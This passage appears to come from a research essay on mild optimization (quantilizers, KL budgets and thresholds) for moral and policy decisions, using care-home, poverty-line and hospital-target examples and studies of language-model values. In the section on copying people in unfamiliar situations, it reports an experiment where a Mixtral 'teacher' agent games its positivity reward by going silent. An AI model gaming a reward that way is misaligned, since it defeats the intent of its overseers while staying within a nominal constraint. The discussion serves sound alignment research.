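Suppose that true value follows the best-of-n curve d(1 − 0.25d), but the interviews detect only 60% of the harm, so the ministry sees d(1 − 0.15d). It will stop at 11 nats instead of the optimal 4 and keep just over half of the possible gain. If the interviews detect less than half of the harm, the ministry will stop so late that residents are worse off than if it had never started. A better measure therefore helps only if it detects most of the harm that the records miss.

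People who disagree about the target will also disagree about the turning point, however good their data. On Ord's graph, someone who cares only about total happiness sees no turning point, while someone who also values other things sees one just before the end.

Finding the peak by experiment is also far slower and riskier with people than with text. Gao and colleagues could generate tens of thousands of answers and discard them. A ministry learns that it has gone too far only after residents have lived with the result, and it may have time for only one experiment a year.

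The general shape of the curve does carry over, and it gives a reason to start small. In the best-of-n example, choosing the best of six options brought three-quarters of the greatest possible gain, and getting the remaining quarter took another 142 options. This reason holds only if the curve rises at first, and selecting on some indicators does harm from the first step. But a ministry can check the first step much more easily than it can find the peak. It can take some ordinary policies with slightly better records than the rest, send people to the homes that follow them, and see whether the residents are better off.

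## Whether any base distribution is safe for moral choices

That check only compares ordinary policies with one another. If most of what ministries do to care-home residents is wrong, a policy with a slightly better record may still be wrong. Quantilizers and KL budgets both start from ordinary behaviour, so somebody has to decide whose behaviour is good enough to use as the base.

A base distribution for moral choices must carry little expected harm, because a quantilizer can multiply the expected hidden harm by up to 1/q. It must also give real improvements enough probability to be drawn, because a quantilizer can raise their probability by a factor of at most 1/q. A ministry that never changed anything would provide a predictable base distribution, but no draw from it could improve a resident's life.

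Both conditions are easy to meet when people steer a robot to make coffee. Everyone can see a spilled cup, and people already do everything needed to make a very good one. The conditions are harder to meet in ethics, because the people whose conduct makes up the base distribution usually also judge whether that conduct does harm, and some of the greatest improvements, such as the abolition of slavery, began as proposals that most people in power rejected.

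### Wrongs that nobody notices

*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) gives two arguments that modern Western societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. The wrongs Williams has in mind seriously victimize about a million people a year, or are comparably bad, and much of society shares the blame for them.

One argument is inductive. Almost every earlier society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks that we, like them, know how much moral progress we have made but not how much remains. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but its parents will probably have got nearly everything right. Williams doubts that ours is that generation, because his own parents grew up when Americans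 took racial segregation for granted.

The other argument combines separate risks. Suppose we are 95% sure of each of 15 independent propositions, for example that our prisons, our treatment of animals and our neglect of the global poor are not moral catastrophes. The chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one. A catastrophe can follow from ordinary moral assumptions. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as wrong as killing a million people a year.

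The figure of 46% depends on the errors being independent. Williams points out that many of them exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 54% to 75%. Errors can also occur together, and if all 15 depended on a single mistake, the chance would be only 5%. The inductive argument doesn't depend on this arithmetic and is harder to answer. If modern societies have learned from past errors and tolerate more criticism, a catastrophe is less likely but still possible.

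Williams argues that a base in which people do as little as possible would not avoid the problem, because some of the possible catastrophes are failures to help. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or it may be failing to rescue people from tyrants. Staying out of foreign wars is safe only in the first case.

### Fifty bad policies in a thousand

If every ordinary food policy permits factory farming, so will every policy a quantilizer draws from them, whatever q is. The quantilizer can't make the practice more common, but it can make it crueller, because a ministry that ranks policies by how cheap they make meat will favour those that crowd the animals most.

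Wrongs that are common but not universal are more dangerous. In the original example of 1,000 policies, only one suppressed reports of abuse, and drawing from the top tenth was worth 89. Suppose instead that 50 do, each with the same score of 101 and true value of −500.

| Fraction q | Chance of suppression | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random pick) | 5% | 22 |
| 0.76 | 7% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 19 |
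| 0.1 | 50% | −201 |
| 0.05 | 100% | −500 |

The best possible q gains less than four points over ignoring the ranking, and the q that worked well before now gives very bad results. Taylor's bound still holds, but at q = 0.1 it now allows a hidden cost of 300 points. With as few as nine of the 1,000 policies suppressing reports, instead of 50, a draw from the top tenth is worth less than a random pick.

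Nobody can tell from the scores which of these two worlds the ministry is in. An audit would help if the auditors recognized suppression as wrong, but if their whole society thought decent families kept such matters private, they would pass all 50 policies.

### Reforms are rare

Suppose that one ordinary policy in 10,000 is a profound reform. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most 1% of the time. To have an even chance of choosing it, the ministry would need a q of 1 in 5,000. At that setting, any disaster with a base probability of 1 in 5,000 could also become certain.

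The reform gets even this 1% only if it scores in the top hundredth, and moral reforms often score badly at first. If a ministry begins to treat emotional neglect as abuse, its recorded abuse will rise. If the ranking penalizes all recorded abuse, this reform will rank near the bottom, and the quantilizer will never pick it at any q small enough to be useful.

Repetition makes reforms a little more likely, just as it adds to the risk of lasting harms. If a ministry keeps a reform once it adopts it, a 1% chance of adoption each year adds up to about 40% over 50 years.

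Ordinary conduct lacks what Ord, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, called "reformative power". He said that the more a moral theory departs from current beliefs, the less likely it is to contain the prejudices of its time, and so the more reformative power it has. Utilitarianism is the main example. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham used it to argue for legal protection for animals, better treatment of prisoners and an end to the criminalization of homosexuality, and John Stuart Mill later used it to argue for women's legal rights. Ord also cautioned that a theory that clashes with many of our intuitions will sometimes clash with the correct ones.

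The two conditions for a good base therefore conflict. Staying close to what people already do keeps out strange new harms, but it also keeps out most reforms and preserves existing harms.

### Where else a base could come from

The argument for using present practice is that people have lived with it, so most of its quick and obvious harms are already known. A ministry can also estimate the probabilities from its own files. But experience is a poor guide to harms that are slow or whose victims can't complain, which are the harms Williams fears most.

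A ministry could limit the base distribution to practices that people endorse on reflection. This would exclude many wrongs that come from haste, habit or weakness, since a tired care worker who sedates a resident to get a quiet night might not defend it the next morning. But it would still include wrongs that people sincerely believe are right. Williams suspects that many inquisitors and colonizers believed in what they were doing, and further thought might only have given them better excuses. There is also no record of what people would endorse on reflection, so somebody has to guess.

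Panels of experts or ordinary citizens can consider a policy that no ministry has tried, and the share of members who would choose it can serve as its base probability. If one member in 20 favours a reform, its probability is 5%, not 1 in 10,000. A large panel also averages out its members' separate mistakes, but not a mistake they all learned from the same culture. A thousand people who have never doubted that pigs are food are not much more reliable on that question than one such person. When members disagree, the result depends on who chose the panel. Williams notes that experts have reached near consensus about climate change and vaccines, but not about moral theory.

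A moral parliament gives seats to theories instead of people, in proportion to how likely each theory seems to be true. A ministry could draw a seat at random and do what its theory recommends. This base has the most reformative power. If a theory holds 5% of the seats, the reform it ranks highest has a base probability of 5%, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise to as much as 50%. But the quantilizer can do the same for a mistaken theory's top recommendation, such as filling the universe with rats drugged into bliss. The parliament could let a majority of theories veto any action they rate as abhorrent, but for most of history a majority of respectable theories would have accepted slavery and might have vetoed its abolition.

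A language model trained on human text has practical advantages over all of these. It can produce thousands of proposals with little effort, and it assigns each an explicit probability, which quantilization requires and no panel can easily supply. Its training text includes reformers and their critics as well as ordinary officials. But what people write differs from what they do, and the model's proposals are guesses in situations the text doesn't cover.

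### Copying people in unfamiliar situations

A KL budget gives little protection in new situations if the base distribution only imitates trusted people. Cohen and colleagues showed why in an experiment with the language model Mixtral, in which one copy of the model played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher earned a reward for how positive the student's replies sounded, and had a budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence for the whole conversation.

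The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Silence was unlikely at the start, so the teacher used most of its budget to begin it. After a few empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the agent with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time, and over the agent with a 10-nat budget 85% of the time.

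A budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something with a base probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student's friendly remarks with silence. The agent stayed fairly close to the model of human conversation while moving much further from how real people behave. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect. With the larger budget, they had a higher share of empty replies, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

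Quantilizers limit the damage better, but they sample from the same base distribution. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that no decent official would do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it one time in ten. The risk is greatest in new situations with no past decisions to copy, such as the first year that robots look after residents at night.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of the trusted people's behaviour that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the correct explanation is among those it keeps, it never makes an action more likely than the trusted people would. It needs help less often as it learns. In 2024 they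 knew of no practical way to compute the imitator.

Used as a moral base, such an imitator would exclude anything the trusted people never do. This would protect against new kinds of cruelty, but not against the wrongs those people already commit. It would also hinder reform, because the imitator gives a change zero probability if, under even one plausible explanation of their behavior, people would never make it. The imitator can still ask for help, but this allows reform only if the person who answers wants it.

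### Whose morality a language model reproduces

The natural base for a language model is the model before it is trained to follow instructions. Researchers can't easily find out what values such a model has. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three of these models, when given survey questions, picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Their answers reflect the order of the options, so they don't measure the models' values.

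Models give more meaningful answers after supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example responses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama and Qwen models during this training and found that the choice of examples largely determined those opinions. When a small Llama model was trained on conversations between users and ChatGPT, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on synthetic instructions instead, that share hardly changed, but the model became more supportive of immigration. Later training on people's preferences usually changed the models' opinions little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values.

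The effects also differ between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made Llama more likely to let people follow their own preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow cultural norms. Whoever picks the model and its examples therefore chooses much of the base distribution's moral leaning, perhaps unintentionally.

The finished models reflect a narrow range of human opinion. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents from dozens of countries. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any country did.

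Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found the same narrowness in judgments of 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum. Models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When opinion was evenly split, the share of GPT models' verdicts that called the conduct acceptable differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 82% of the values they cited in their reasons, compared with 35% for people's ten most common. This matters because reform is likely to start from considerations that few people mention. Russo and colleagues partly closed the gap by prompting models with sets of values drawn from human answers, so a designer can widen the base somewhat, but only with values that people already cite.

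It is less clear how to interpret a model whose average opinion differs from people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared 21 models' ratings of how wrong various acts are with those of a national sample of Americans. Most models rated cruelty and unfairness as more wrong than the Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as less wrong. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

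Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three leading models for advice on family, marriage and work while posing as users from ten countries. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers, which suggests that the models had learned an old stereotype. The comparison is rough because two other language models scored the advice and the study matched each dilemma with a single survey question.

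Part of the gap came from a question about women's careers after marriage, on which the models were far more supportive than local opinion in many countries. Some readers will see this as foreign values displacing local ones, and others as the kind of reform that an ordinary base almost never contains. The measurements don't show which view is right. If Williams is right about ordinary opinion, agreeing with it doesn't make a base safe, but if a model disagrees with everyone, no record of human experience supports its views.

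Models can also differ from the public overall and still share its blind spots. According to *Speciesism in AI* (2025), most models scored slightly better than the average person on a standard questionnaire about prejudice against animals. But when asked to complete statements about animals, they almost always refused for cats, dogs and dolphins, and often complied for pigs, cows and chickens, using euphemisms and familiar excuses for harming them. If the treatment of farmed animals is one of Williams's catastrophes, a base distribution built from such a model would include it.

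### Revising the base

A defender of ordinary conduct can reply that the base distribution doesn't have to be right forever. A base drawn from American law in 1850 would have included slavery, but one drawn today would not. On this view, a society should choose cautiously from what it does now and update the base as its morals improve.

Williams gives this reply some support. Williams argues that we can't guard against every possible catastrophe separately, but we can make all of them easier to correct by investing heavily in moral and scientific understanding and keeping policies easy to change. One suggestion is the sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless people who have lived under it choose to renew it. As a warning, Williams cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. It would also have blocked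 any later amendment on the subject, but the states never ratified it.

For a wrong on the scale that Williams describes, waiting ten years for the next revision means ten million more victims. Waiting may still be better if hasty reforms would do more harm, but with a conservative base, the harm from delay stays small only if revisions come quickly.

Revisions to the base have to rest on evidence other than the indicator. The most obvious revision, replacing the base with whatever the ministry has recently done, fails this test because the ministry used the indicator to select those policies. Suppose the base contains 1,000 policies, and the one that scores highest on the indicator is suppression. The ministry draws from the top tenth, and the policies it draws become the next base. The second round then draws from the top hundredth of the original thousand, and the third draws from the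 top thousandth, which contains only suppression. Each round uses a q of 0.1, which looks cautious, but after three rounds the ministry has become a maximizer.

Such evidence has to be very good, because most departures from ordinary practice are probably not improvements. Suppose that one new practice in 100 is an improvement and the rest are harmful, and that reviewers accept 80% of the improvements and only 5% of the harmful practices. About 86% of the practices they add to the base will be harmful. For at least half of the additions to be improvements, the reviewers could accept no more than about one in 120 of the harmful practices.

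#### Can history show the direction?

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make revising values something an AI system could learn. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they trained language models on text from that century to stand in for its people. An AI system then moves through the centuries and learns from each model's preferences. In one task it has to keep up with changing values, and in another it has to anticipate later ones. In a third, its output also influences the simulated people, and the test is whether their values still end up close to those of later centuries.

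Qiu and colleagues compared systems that retrained on each century's preferences with systems that projected past changes forward. Neither approach was consistently better. Projection was better at anticipating later values with one training method and slightly worse with another. Extending the latest change in a straight line usually did worse than either retraining or a more complex projection. They call these results exploratory. Almost all the documents were in English, and the models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent, perhaps partly because each started from a model already trained on modern text.

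The main difficulty would remain even with better data, because ProgressGym counts closeness to later values as progress. That makes sense for the abolition of slavery, but the same measure would count a century of growing cruelty as an improvement. ProgressGym's designers deliberately made no assumption about which direction is better. A system trained this way could predict how a society will revise its base distribution, but it couldn't judge whether the society should make that revision.

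#### When the evidence comes from the model's own users

If language models supply the base distribution, their users will supply much of the evidence for revising it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this can go wrong. In its model, a group of people estimate a quantity from their own noisy observations, and all of them consult the same AI adviser, which in turn learns from their beliefs. Each person treats the adviser's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly.

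Let N be the number of people plus the adviser, λ₁ the weight that the adviser gives to each person's view, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the adviser's. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes certain of something false, however many observations its members make. With 100 people, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. The danger doesn't automatically grow with the number of users, because people tend to give less weight to each voice in a larger crowd. But the model also assumes that everyone keeps observing the truth directly, which is optimistic for moral questions.

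The team then simulated 100 people with a language model, and in each of four debates their opinions converged near one extreme. The team also examined a year of real conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three updates to the models. When the team followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

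Even a weak effect of this kind matters to a ministry that plans to revise its base distribution by surveying the public. If a model's advice has described sedation as kind for ten years, a survey that finds wide support for sedation partly reflects that advice. A careful reviewer would give more weight to evidence the model couldn't have shaped, such as medical examinations of the residents or opinions recorded before people began using the model.

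The choice of reviewer matters as much as the evidence. Officials have a stake in present practice, and the public may overlook the same harms they do. The people harmed by a practice have the best reason to object to it, and relatives or independent advocates can speak for many care-home residents. Pigs and people not yet born have no such witnesses, and anyone who speaks for them must first persuade the reviewers that their interests count.

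## Who sets a moral threshold, and where

A ministry that satisfices needs no base distribution, only a threshold, such as fewer than 500 recorded cases of abuse or nobody living on less than $3 a day. But the ministry can't determine that threshold from data. A survey can show how many people live on less than $3 a day and what they go without. Whether someone on $3.10 has enough is a moral question, and people who accept the same survey results disagree about it.

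"Enough" can also mean a floor or a stopping point. A floor is a level everyone should reach because life below it is bad. A stopping point is where someone should stop pushing an indicator because higher scores are no longer good evidence of improvement. Moral philosophers mostly argue about floors, while mild optimization needs stopping points, and the two may not coincide. Care homes may still be cruel when their abuse records stop being reliable. The ministry then needs a better measure, because pushing for better records won't bring residents up to the floor.

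### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known defence of floors in 1987. He argued that if everyone had enough, it wouldn't matter morally that some people had more than others. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism. In one of his examples, there are 40 units of medicine for ten people, and each person needs five units to survive. If everyone gets an equal share of four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people saves eight lives.

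Frankfurt holds that people have enough money when they are content with what they have, or when it would be reasonable for them to be content. But someone who has never expected much may be content with very little, and we can't decide whether that is reasonable without a moral judgement about what people are owed.

Roger Crisp, who defended sufficiency in 2003, based the threshold on compassion. In his view, non-trivial benefits to people for whom an impartial and virtuous observer would feel compassion take priority over benefits to everyone else. Above that level, nobody has priority. Crisp pointed out that it would be odd to insist on giving fine wine to the rich before the very rich on the grounds that the rich are worse off. The example is persuasive, but it shows only that priority for the worse off ends at some level. Crisp suggested that 80 years of high-quality life might be enough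 for anyone, a standard far above any official poverty line.

Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarizes two claims that Paula Casal distinguishes in her reply to sufficientarians. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold. The negative thesis is that certain other demands of fair distribution no longer matter once they do. Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority for the worse off but can't replace them. The negative thesis is hard to accept. Suppose a government needs money, and everyone will still have enough no matter who pays. The thesis implies that the government could fairly take the whole sum from nurses and nothing from billionaires.

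Sufficientarians face problems wherever they set the line. If it is low, they ignore huge inequalities among people above it. If it is high, nearly everyone is below it, and it gives little guidance about whom to help first. Giving absolute priority to people below a high line is also extremely expensive, because there will always be someone with a rare disease whom another million might bring slightly closer to it.

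*What is Wrong with Sufficiency?* (2019) argues that the way out of this dilemma is to use several thresholds. A country might treat hunger as an emergency and poor housing as a serious but lesser claim. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) distinguishes several thresholds on one scale, such as income, from separate thresholds for separate goods, such as health and schooling. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers adding an upper limit on how much anyone may have. Whoever adds a threshold or limit must also justify where it is set.

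Liam Shields proposed a less abrupt change at the threshold. The case for giving someone another dollar may weaken steadily as they get richer, then weaken at a different rate once they have enough. *Why not More Equality?* points out that people who accept this shift can still object to inequality among those who have enough. The shift also makes a misplaced threshold less harmful, because a person just above it loses only some of their priority.

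### The three-dollar line

The World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty is probably the most widely used floor. It began in 1990, when researchers found that the national poverty lines of six very poor countries were worth about $1 a day. In June 2025 the Bank raised it from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day.

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains the calculation. Statisticians took the national poverty lines of 23 countries that were classed as low-income when they last set their line. They converted these lines into 2021 dollars adjusted for local prices, picked the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it to $3.00. The estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

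Nobody had become poorer when the extreme poverty line rose to $3.00 a day. According to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), inflation alone would have raised the line to $2.38. On the new income data, about 540 million people lived below that level in 2024, compared with 817 million below $3.00. About 277 million people therefore count as extremely poor because the line rose by more than inflation.

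The World Bank denies that this reflects higher ambitions. Several low-income countries, mostly in West Africa, had improved their household surveys and found that people consumed more than earlier surveys had recorded. They raised their national poverty lines to match, since the old lines had also been too low to cover basic needs. That is a good reason for a country to change its own line, but the Bank applies the resulting median everywhere. In countries whose surveys have not changed, this has the same effect as adopting a higher moral standard.

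The choice of line also affects how much progress people see in the same surveys. Between 1990 and 2022, about 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty by the $3.00 line. By the Bank's $8.30 line for upper-middle-income countries, the number of poor people rose from 3.7 billion to 3.8 billion, although their share of the growing population fell.

Some researchers want a much higher global poverty line. Our World in Data proposes using one alongside the low line, because the low line leaves out billions of people in great poverty. In August 2026, the World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* conceded that any line is partly arbitrary but defended having a very low one. A line of $30 would, at the margin, shift attention towards Slovakia and Hungary, where unusually many people have incomes just below it. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, makes a similar point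 about Denmark's poverty line, which is of little use for directing scarce aid to the poorest countries because about 90% of people in China live below it. These objections apply only to a high line used alone, because a donor with both lines could direct aid by the low one.

### Eight people and eighty cents

Even a low line can direct help away from the poorest. Suppose the line is $3.00 a day, four people live on $2.80 and four on $1.00, and an official has $0.80 a day to give away. Giving 20 cents to each of the first four brings them up to the line and halves the number of poor people. Giving it to the other four brings them to $1.20 but leaves the number at eight, so an official judged by that number will help the four who need it less.

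Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, set out to design a measure without such faults. Sen required it to rise whenever a poor person loses income, and whenever income passes from a poor person to someone richer. The headcount fails both tests. Sen's index is

S = H[I + (1 − I)G],

where H is the share of people who are poor, I is their average shortfall as a fraction of the line, and G is the Gini coefficient of their incomes, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all the poor have the same.

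| Measure | At the start | After helping those on $2.80 | After helping those on $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People below the line | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $8.80 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Sen's index | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 16.16 | 16.00 | 13.12 |

Total shortfall falls by the same 80 cents either way, so an official judged by this total has no reason to favour either people near the line or the poorest. Squaring each shortfall before adding them up, as James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed in 1984, makes helping the poorest count 19 times as much in this example as helping people near the line.

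Sen's index still favours helping the people on $2.80, because lifting them over the line halves H, and that outweighs the rest of the formula. Economists later revised the index to remove the jump at the line.

Squared shortfalls have their own bias. An official judged by them would help the people on $1.00 even if nine-tenths of the money were lost along the way, which some people would consider wasteful. How much extra weight to give the poorest is another moral choice, and these measures still don't count anyone on $3.01.

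Timmer argues, against the usual view, that sufficientarians should endorse counting how many people reach the threshold. In Frankfurt's example they clearly should, because the fifth unit of medicine saves a life and the first four achieve nothing. No such change happens at the $3.00 poverty line. A paper from the Center for Global Development makes the same criticism of the old $2.15 line, under which someone on $2.14 counted as poor and someone on $2.16 did not. It quotes the social reformer Helen Bosanquet, who wrote in 1903 that poverty lines had "a false air of definiteness". A headcount suits a threshold where something important changes. Otherwise, a measure of how far people fall below it is safer.

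It is harder to show that the global headcount has led anyone to neglect the poorest. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, published in November 2026, average consumption among people below the line rose only from $1.80 a day in 1990 to $1.95 in 2026, while the world average rose from $13 to $22. But when people near the line cross it, the average among those still below falls even if nobody loses anything. In the example above, helping the better-off four lowers that average from $1.90 to $1.00. The Bank also advises governments to use national lines when deciding whom to help, so the global count may influence spending less than its fame might lead people to expect.

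### A target that saved lives

In 2004, England told its hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, later lowered to 95%. Managers of hospitals that did badly risked losing their jobs, according to the NBER summary *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. Nothing special happens to a patient at four hours, so the target seems likely to distort care. Staff could rush someone out at three hours and 55 minutes, or admit them to a ward just to meet the target.

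Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, measured the effects of the four-hour target with a method called bunching. The number of patients leaving should change smoothly with time since arrival if there is no target, but under the target more patients than expected leave just before four hours and fewer than expected just after. Researchers estimate the smooth curve from waits well away from the limit, then compare it with actual departures near the limit to find how much the target changed waiting times.

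The target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, so the target did distort medical decisions. But mortality fell by 14%.

To find out why, Gruber and colleagues compared patients with more and less severe conditions, and hospitals with more and less crowding. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, but they didn't fall more where admissions rose more. This suggests that faster care explains the fall in deaths, although the researchers caution on VoxEU, an economics website, that these comparisons don't establish cause.

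A distorted decision therefore doesn't prove that a target has passed its turning point. Long waits can be dangerous, so staff who met the target by working faster were helping patients. The researchers could also check the result against deaths, which a hospital can't reduce by stopping the clock on a patient's wait. But they compared a threshold with no threshold, so their result can't show whether a reward for every minute saved would have done better or worse. It also can't show effects that neither the clock nor the death records capture, such as whether anyone had time to talk to a frightened patient.

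### Setting the level when people disagree

#### A level most theories accept

People who disagree about justice can still agree that a starving person doesn't have enough. Timmer notes that people may agree on clear cases of deprivation without agreeing on an exact line. Asterisk's *Between the Lines*, a history of poverty lines, describes how the social researcher Seebohm Rowntree applied this idea by choosing a line so low that no reasonable person could oppose helping those below it. The budget behind this line assumed that the wage earner never missed a day's work. Rowntree knew that even people slightly above the line might be unable to stay healthy, so he also tried slightly higher lines and separately counted families who looked wretched.

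A family just above such a line could object that it was left out for the sake of consensus. Egalitarians could also object, because they think fairness requires much more than keeping people alive. And a line based on what most theories accept doesn't protect those whose suffering most theories overlook, as most once overlooked the suffering of slaves.

Timmer suggests several ways to treat people in the disputed range above the clear cases. Officials could count them as below the line, put the burden of proof on anyone who claims they have enough, or use their own discretion. Counting them as below the line is the cautious choice for a floor, but for a stopping point it is more cautious to count disputed cases as already past it. If people disagree about whether the harm starts at 80 or at 95, a cautious official stops at 80.

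#### A public procedure

The Bank's median is an example of a procedure anyone can check. No single government can move it far by choosing an extreme line, and the Bank doesn't have to decide what poor people need. But poor people could object that governments set the national lines, and that a government makes its own record look better by choosing a low one.

A procedure for setting a threshold also needs rules about when to repeat it. A commission led by the economist Tony Atkinson advised the World Bank to leave its poverty line unchanged until 2030, the deadline for the United Nations goal of ending extreme poverty. The World Bank (2016) disagreed with only four of the commission's 21 recommendations. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) criticizes the Bank for changing the line twice since the commission's advice.

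A fixed line lets people judge a promise by the standard that applied when it was made, while a revised line uses better evidence. The World Bank reduces this conflict by recalculating poverty back to 1990 and continuing to publish estimates in 2017 prices, so readers can compare the two. The revision put the Bank's own goal of 3% or less by 2030 further out of reach, so it wasn't self-serving. The World Bank (2026) projected a rate of 9.8% for 2026 in its September 2026 update.

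#### A level below the suspected turning point

Someone who wants a stopping point can estimate where harm begins and set the threshold below that estimate. The ministry with 1,000 policies shows why it is better to err on the low side. Lowering its threshold from 90 to 80 reduces expected true value by only two points, but raising it from 90 to 99 reduces it by 44.

This method requires at least a rough idea of where the turning point is, and a utilitarian who cares only about total happiness may object that there isn't one. People still below the floor have a more serious objection. If recorded abuse is a trustworthy guide only down to 500 cases, the residents in those cases can fairly ask what the ministry will do for them once it stops trying to lower the number.

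#### A bar that moves

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2026) compares every programme with a benchmark, the value per dollar of doubling the consumption of someone who lives on $2.15 a day. It generally funds programmes that do at least 6 times as much good per dollar as this benchmark, a bar it lowered from 8 times earlier in 2026 because it expected to have more money. It estimates that the change may lead to about $90 million in grants this year that it might not otherwise have made.

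GiveWell's bar works more like a maximizer's cut-off than the satisficer's threshold it resembles. GiveWell sets the bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. Someone trying to do the most good with a fixed sum would do much the same, starting with the best programme and working down the list until the money ran out. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, expects its 2026 support to roughly equalize GiveWell's margin and its own bar. A maximizer would also want them to be equal, because if one were higher, moving a dollar there would do more good.

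In practice GiveWell is milder than this suggests. It calls its estimates extremely rough, and when they are close it relies heavily on other evidence, such as an organisation's track record. It uses the estimates mainly to check whether a programme clears the bar, and doesn't intend them to rank the programmes above it. In 2025, when the bar was 8 times the benchmark, GiveWell estimated that its grants averaged about 16 times.

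A charity rated at 7 could object that it missed the threshold in 2025 and met it in 2026 without improving. GiveWell can answer that the same money did more good elsewhere in 2025, which is a maximizer's answer. Someone who disagrees with GiveWell about how much extra income is as valuable as preventing a death could object to the whole ranking.

The benchmark also depends on an old judgement about poverty. GiveWell chose $2.15 a day because it matched the World Bank's poverty line at the time, and has kept it. The Bank's new line is about a quarter higher after inflation, so doubling the consumption of someone at that line would cost about a quarter more. If GiveWell switched its benchmark to the new line and changed nothing else, a programme now rated at 6 would be rated at about 7.5, and some programmes that now fall below the bar of 6 would clear it.

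### When a floor becomes a ceiling

People may stop trying once they have met a threshold. More than a hundred economies now have extreme poverty rates below 1%, so they have almost no further progress to make against the $3.00 line. England's four-hour target gives an emergency department no more credit for seeing everyone in two hours than for seeing them in just under four.

This follows from the negative thesis, or from rewarding people only for meeting the threshold, not from having a floor. Using several thresholds helps, because a country that has nearly ended extreme poverty may still have many people living on less than $8.30 a day, and the United Kingdom measures its own poverty against a line of about $30 a day.

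Another remedy is to raise the threshold whenever people meet it, but this can leave the poorest behind indefinitely if progress is measured by a headcount. Suppose the official in the earlier example has lifted four people to $3.00, and the government then raises the line to $3.20. All eight people now count as poor, and the official can halve the count again by splitting another 80 cents a day among the same four. The official can repeat this after every rise while the other four stay on $1.00.

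Raising the threshold can also bring maximizing back. If it rises every time someone meets it, it stops only when nobody can go any higher, and then only the maximizer's choice meets it. A ministry can slow this by raising the threshold only when independent inspectors find that residents are better off, but the inspectors can judge only a rise that has already happened. In the example of the thousand policies, they would probably approve the results of a threshold of 99, and the next rise could leave the suppression policy as the only one that meets the threshold.

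Adding a new measure is usually a safer way to become more ambitious than raising the threshold on an old one. A government that has brought nearly everyone up to $3.00 a day could next set a modest threshold for schooling or clean water, where a little pressure is more likely to do good. The World Bank already publishes a poverty measure that includes more than money. The government might still neglect anything its measures leave out, and someone would have to decide how much schooling is enough.
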